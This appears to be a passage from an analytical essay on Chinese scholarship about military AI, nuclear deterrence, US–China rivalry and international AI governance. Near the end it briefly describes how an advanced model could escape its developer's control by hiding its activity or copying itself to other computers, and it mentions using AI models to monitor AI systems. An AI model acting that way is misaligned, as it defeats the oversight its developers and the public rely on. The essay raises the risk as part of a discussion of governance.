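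The war in Ukraine supports them. Both armies use drones on an enormous scale, yet hundreds of thousands of soldiers have been killed or wounded. Casualties can fall towards zero only for a side whose people the enemy can't reach. That fits a great power attacking a much weaker country far better than a war between equals, so Feng's argument about the threshold of war is most convincing where the gap in power is widest.

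Jia and Wang expect the opposite effect between equals. They argue that AI makes it easier for China and the United States to destroy each other's command centres, airfields and aircraft carriers, and that this makes both more reluctant to fight. This is too optimistic, because if each side can cripple the other's forces, the side that strikes first has an advantage, and in a crisis both might be afraid to wait. Nuclear deterrence avoids much of this problem because enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate. Jia and Wang raise the distant possibility that drone swarms could give conventional forces a similar ability to retaliate.

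### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Jia and Wang have a stronger case on nuclear weapons, and they cite Feng among those who expect AI to affect this field. They argue that AI can analyse only what sensors detect. Drones with conventional warheads can't destroy hardened silos, and would struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in the mountains or every submarine in the ocean. They also couldn't intercept missiles in the later stages of flight. Each great power would therefore still be able to retaliate, and none would gain a motive to strike first or a need to launch on the first warning. Leaders would then have no reason to decide faster.

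Ding and Jiang, by contrast, think AI could help the United States find Chinese missiles and submarines and strengthen its missile defences, and so weaken China's confidence that it could retaliate. Much of their evidence is reports about American programmes, and it doesn't show that any of these programmes can find enough of China's weapons to make a first strike safe. But deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. If Beijing feared that its weapons were vulnerable, it might act on that fear even if Jia and Wang were right about the physics.

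Ding and Jiang also describe a route to nuclear war that doesn't require vulnerable weapons. A system trained on very little data could mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one, or an enemy could deceive it with false radar signals, and a commander in a hurry might believe it. Jia and Wang say that AI doesn't influence strategic decisions as long as nuclear strategy stays the same, but they don't address this risk. A secure arsenal removes a good reason to attack and gives leaders more time to discover a mistake, but it can't prevent one.

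Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those commitments do not settle how much of the advice behind such a decision comes from a machine.

Ding and Jiang recommend that China respond to the United States by building up its own AI-enabled forces, as Feng and Zhou would predict of a state that thinks it is behind. But Ding and Jiang also want China to use AI in its early-warning and command systems to give leaders more time and better information. This would weaken the pressure to hand decisions to machines, unless rivals used up the extra time by making their own attacks faster.

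## Security risks, US–China rivalry and rules for AI

In their 2018 article "National security in the age of artificial intelligence", Feng and Lu Chuanying recommend that governments manage the dangers through greater awareness of the risks, a system of governance, the capacity to regulate, and international cooperation. A government can start on the first three at home, but cooperation depends on rivals. Most of what Feng has since said or co-written about rules for AI concerns international cooperation.

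The domestic and international tasks both depend on checking what companies do. A regulator that can't test a model can't tell whether a company has broken a rule about it, and a government that can't check its own companies can give a foreign partner little proof that they comply.

### Security and development

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In the 2023 SIIS report that Feng co-wrote, Lu and colleagues treat *anquan* as a condition of development, because without it a country may lose what it has gained. They also repeat the reform-era slogan "development is the top priority" and write that domestic rules should not hold back technological and industrial progress.

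These principles are compatible as long as safer AI is also more useful, but they conflict when, for example, a test shows that a profitable model could help someone build a biological weapon. Lu and colleagues call for a reasonable balance but don't say which should take priority.

Their main example is the interim measures on generative AI that China's internet regulator and other ministries issued in July 2023. The measures encourage the technology and also set ethical requirements for what it produces. However, they cover services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to a company that develops a model and uses it only internally. This exclusion matters for the most advanced models, which developers may run for months before releasing them. According to CGAIG, Maxime Stauffer of the Simon Institute, speaking at the same forum as Feng in 2026, distinguished between governing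 how companies develop AI and governing how they deploy it.

### China's path into rule-making

Lu and colleagues sort international rules into five areas: ethics, international security, technical safety, innovation and social development. Ethics has the widest agreement, since 193 states adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In February 2023, more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, signed a statement in The Hague calling for responsible use of military AI. Neither text is binding. Under innovation, Lu and colleagues mostly list national plans for research spending, such as those of Japan, South Korea and the United States. These plans are closer to competition than to rules, because they don't limit what any country may do.

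The report's account of who writes the rules for AI is openly political. It describes a United Nations that wants a larger role, a group of Western countries trying to control the process, and developing countries that have little say. It accuses Britain of planning its 2023 AI safety summit to gain control of the debate. China attended the summit a few weeks after the report's date and, like the United States, signed the declaration. Britain may still have had the motives the report alleges, but Beijing evidently thought a Western-led meeting could be worth joining.

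Lu and colleagues recommend that China work mainly through the UN, help developing countries build AI and speak for themselves, set up talks on AI stability with the United States and other leading powers, and give Chinese companies a large part in writing the rules. The last proposal is hard to reconcile with Feng's 2018 warning that technology companies would take over powers of the state. Lu and colleagues want the companies to be the "main force in international rulemaking" and argue that these companies know the risks best. They also call them the industry's main beneficiaries, which is a good reason to consult them but a poor reason to give them that role.

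The most specific proposal is a binding agreement to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons. In the Chinese edition, the agreement is due before 2026, but states had not agreed to such a treaty when that year began. A ban on use alone would also let armies develop and store the weapons, so inspectors might find no violation until a war started.

The two editions also differ in how they describe the role China should seek in making international rules. In Chinese, the authors urge the country to strive for *zhudaoquan* (主导权), a leading or dominant role, which the English edition translates as "the initiative". They use the same word when they accuse the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolise that role, but there the English edition has "dominance". The translator may have wanted a politer phrase, and the Chinese word can mean leadership without control. But an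 English reader would think the Western countries were seeking something worse than China is.

### Three disruptions

Feng's talk at Fudan in April 2026 was more pessimistic. He said that rapid technical change, growing military threats and competition between great powers disrupt AI governance.

Legislators may spend years on rules for chatbots, and by the time the rules apply, companies are selling agents that act on their own. On military threats, Feng said armed forces had built large language models into their command systems and greatly shortened the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. He added that they had tested drone swarms and robotic dogs in combat.

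Feng described a cycle in which the United States restricts exports and China replaces what it can no longer buy. Washington limits sales of advanced chips and keeps an entity list of foreign organisations that suppliers can't serve without a licence. China responds by developing its own chips faster and adapting its models to run on them. Much of the software beneath a model is written for one maker's chips, so engineers have to rewrite and test it for another's. Once a company has done this, it has less reason to return to American chips, even if Washington relaxes the controls. Feng concluded that the two countries are forming parallel technology ecosystems.

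This has a consequence for arms control that Feng didn't mention. Chips are among the few parts of AI that outsiders can count, since only a few factories make the advanced ones. As long as Chinese companies buy from the same suppliers as everyone else, foreign governments can use sales records to get some idea of how much computing power China has, but they learn less as China makes more of its own chips. Export controls may slow a rival down, but they also make a later agreement on computing power harder to verify.

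The separation is less complete for models than for chips, because foreign companies can use China's open-weight models. Lu Chuanying, who has moved from SIIS to Tongji University, was more hopeful than Feng at a companion session the same day. According to CGAIG, he said that American developers focus on models and Chinese developers on applications, and that the two approaches could converge over time.

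Feng said that the governance systems of China, the United States and the European Union are developing in parallel "without substantive convergence", while the UN moves slowly. The three have different priorities. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk and places more duties on the riskier ones. Daniel Gros of Bocconi University told the forum that Europe leads in regulation but lags in industry. Zhao Minghao, an expert on the United States at Fudan, says in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (2026) that American policy has shifted from managing risk to speeding up innovation. China tries both to promote the industry and to control its output.

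Still, governments sometimes regulate the same thing without coordinating. Li Wenlong of Zhejiang University pointed out at the companion session that China, the EU, Brazil and parts of the United States were all preparing laws or standards for labelling AI-generated content. Their technical requirements may differ, but they agree that people should be able to tell when AI made a picture. Feng's phrase fits military AI much better than everyday uses such as generating pictures.

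Feng's talk was almost entirely diagnosis. The only proposal in the organisers' account is that all countries should take a larger part in governance and seek to balance it with development, "through both competition and practical engagement". Few governments would object to that, but it includes no specific steps. Zhao was more concrete, proposing that China and the United States divide the subject into modules and make progress where they can, for example by aligning standards or working together against cybercrime. A dispute about chips would then be less likely to stop talks on other issues.

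### What changed after April 2026

Feng also said that the overall landscape of AI governance had not changed fundamentally. Several events in the following months tested this judgement.

In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026). The UN had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva a few days earlier. China had proposed the organisation in 2025, and Xi Jinping called it an important milestone in the history of AI, the *People's Daily* reported. China also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which would average fewer than ten per country a year if more than a hundred countries shared them. It also planned AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN.

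These measures are close to what Lu and colleagues recommended in 2023. Their report also drew on existing policy, so the similarity doesn't show that it influenced the government. The head of a digital-economy institute in Singapore told Xinhua that global governance was moving from initiatives to institutions. He also warned that rules that control risk without helping poorer countries build their own capacity could create a new kind of inequality.

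However, a new institution can add to the number of separate tracks. The 29 signatories are about 15% of the UN's membership. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan supports the organisation, but he writes in *WAICO落地后，推动全球南方人工智能合作还需打通三个堵点* ("After WAICO's launch, three bottlenecks to clear in AI cooperation with the Global South") that the risk of fragmented rules and rival blocs is still rising. Later in July, Feng published a short comment on AI in scientific research in the newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, in which he welcomed a move from human leadership to collaboration between people and machines. He seems much less worried about this change in a laboratory than in a crisis between states, perhaps because scientists can repeat an experiment.

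The talks between China and the United States are a harder test of his claim. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September. At a summit that month, the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue, with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A foreign journalist then asked China's foreign ministry whether China had accepted the narrower American approach, focused on safety and early warning, in place of its own broader programme. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

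Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails. According to China's account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. If both sides meant it, it goes further than the position Xi and President Biden took in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also directly affect the race to remove human choice that Feng and Zhou predicted.

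Feng doesn't say what would count as a fundamental change. If he meant binding rules that China, the United States and the EU all accept, his judgement was still right in December. But he spoke before the Chinese and US governments agreed on a way to warn each other about incidents, which could matter a great deal in an emergency even if their laws never converge.

### Symbiotic competition

Cai Cuihong, who works on technology and US–China relations at Fudan, expects the rivalry to have more limits than Feng's talk suggests. In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap* (2025), she challenges the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. She accepts that AI makes great powers stronger and gives them more to compete over, including technology, rules and public narratives. But she argues that it also binds them together in what she calls "symbiotic competition".

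Cai describes three kinds of symbiosis between China and the United States. Economic symbiosis comes from interdependent industries, security symbiosis from shared risks, and community symbiosis from scientists and engineers who work together across borders. She concludes that the two countries are unlikely to fall into pure confrontation.

Feng's parallel ecosystems are a problem for the economic part of this argument, because a country has less to lose from a break with its rival once it can make its own chips. Cai also advises China to strengthen its independent technological capabilities, which is sensible protection against an embargo but weakens one of the ties that she expects to prevent conflict. Xiao (2026) argues in *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* that no country can control AI alone, because it depends on global supply chains,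 shared research and the movement of talent. This dependence supports Cai's argument and may last a long time, but both governments are spending heavily to reduce it.

Shared risk is the more durable tie because it doesn't depend on trade. A criminal group with a powerful hacking model could attack banks in both countries, whoever made the chips. The two governments agreed to the incident channel while their dispute over technology continued, which is some evidence for Cai's view. The agreement is weaker evidence that shared danger prevents conflict, since the United States and the Soviet Union shared the danger of nuclear war for decades and still came close to it.

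Cai also disagrees with Feng about what is wrong with governance. Feng says that institutions lag far behind the technology. At the companion session in April, Cai argued that the problem may be shifting from a lack of institutions to a lack of capacity, and warned of "rules without capability". If she is right, another organisation or treaty will help little until regulators have the staff, computers and access they need to check what companies do. Feng and Lu called for similar regulatory capacity in 2018.

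### The limits of the nuclear analogy

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Lu and colleagues thought such a body might become the basic structure for future rules. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University advise against copying the nuclear model in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025).

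They identify two errors. One is to class AI and nuclear technology together as disruptive and ignore how differently the two work and affect security. The other is to see US–China competition as a new Cold War, which oversimplifies the world and leaves out other actors.

Ding and Jiang's point that software is harder to inspect than missiles supports Su and Jia on the first error. Inspectors can also weigh a country's uranium or plutonium and check whether any is missing. Copying a trained model leaves the original intact, so a similar check would not reveal the copy. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but the same chips can run software for a hospital or an army.

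The Cold War error matters because private companies build most of the leading models, and countries outside the rivalry can download capable ones. The United States and China could keep every promise to each other and still face a dangerous model from somewhere else. Feng's 2018 essay handles this problem better than his 2026 talk, because in the essay he gave companies and scientists their own international role, while the summary of the talk is almost entirely about governments.

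Su and Jia's objections apply most strongly to an inspection agency. Some other Cold War measures would transfer more easily. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, without agreeing on inspections or trusting each other much. The stability dialogue that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023 and the US–China incident channel are similar.

### Verification, enforcement and loss of control

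Lu and colleagues name three principles for the safety of advanced models that are also common among Western safety researchers: people should be able to supervise systems effectively as these develop, understand how they reach decisions, and test them for dangerous capabilities. They also describe the problem of value alignment, or making AI act in line with human goals and ethics, and quote the 2023 statement by AI researchers and company leaders that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

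None of this reappears in their programme for China. A working rule would have to specify which models need testing, who tests them, what result should stop a release, and what happens to a developer that refuses. Lu and colleagues don't settle any of these questions. They rely on the UN as the main forum but don't explain how it could act against a great power that broke the rules. China and the United States can both veto Security Council resolutions, so the council couldn't punish either.

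Feng's texts call for cooperation but also don't explain how one government would check another's software. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested at the companion session that AI models could monitor large AI systems. That might solve the problem of scale, since people can't read everything a model produces, but China and the United States would need a monitor they both trusted.

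The most serious omission from Feng's three disruptions is loss of control. The black-box risk that Feng and Zhou described in 2018 arises when a state hands its strategy to a machine that chooses badly. An advanced model could also escape its developer's control by hiding what it is doing or copying itself to other computers, even without any contest between states. Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, told Phoenix Television in September 2026 that out-of-control AI would threaten all of humanity, and gave preventing this as one reason for China and the United States to cooperate.

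The incident channel could help only if the developer notices the problem and tells its government, and the government then tells its main rival. Both have reasons to keep quiet, since the company could lose customers and the government would reveal a weakness that the other side might exploit. China and the United States could make reporting less risky by agreeing in advance which incidents to report and how little technical detail a first warning must contain.
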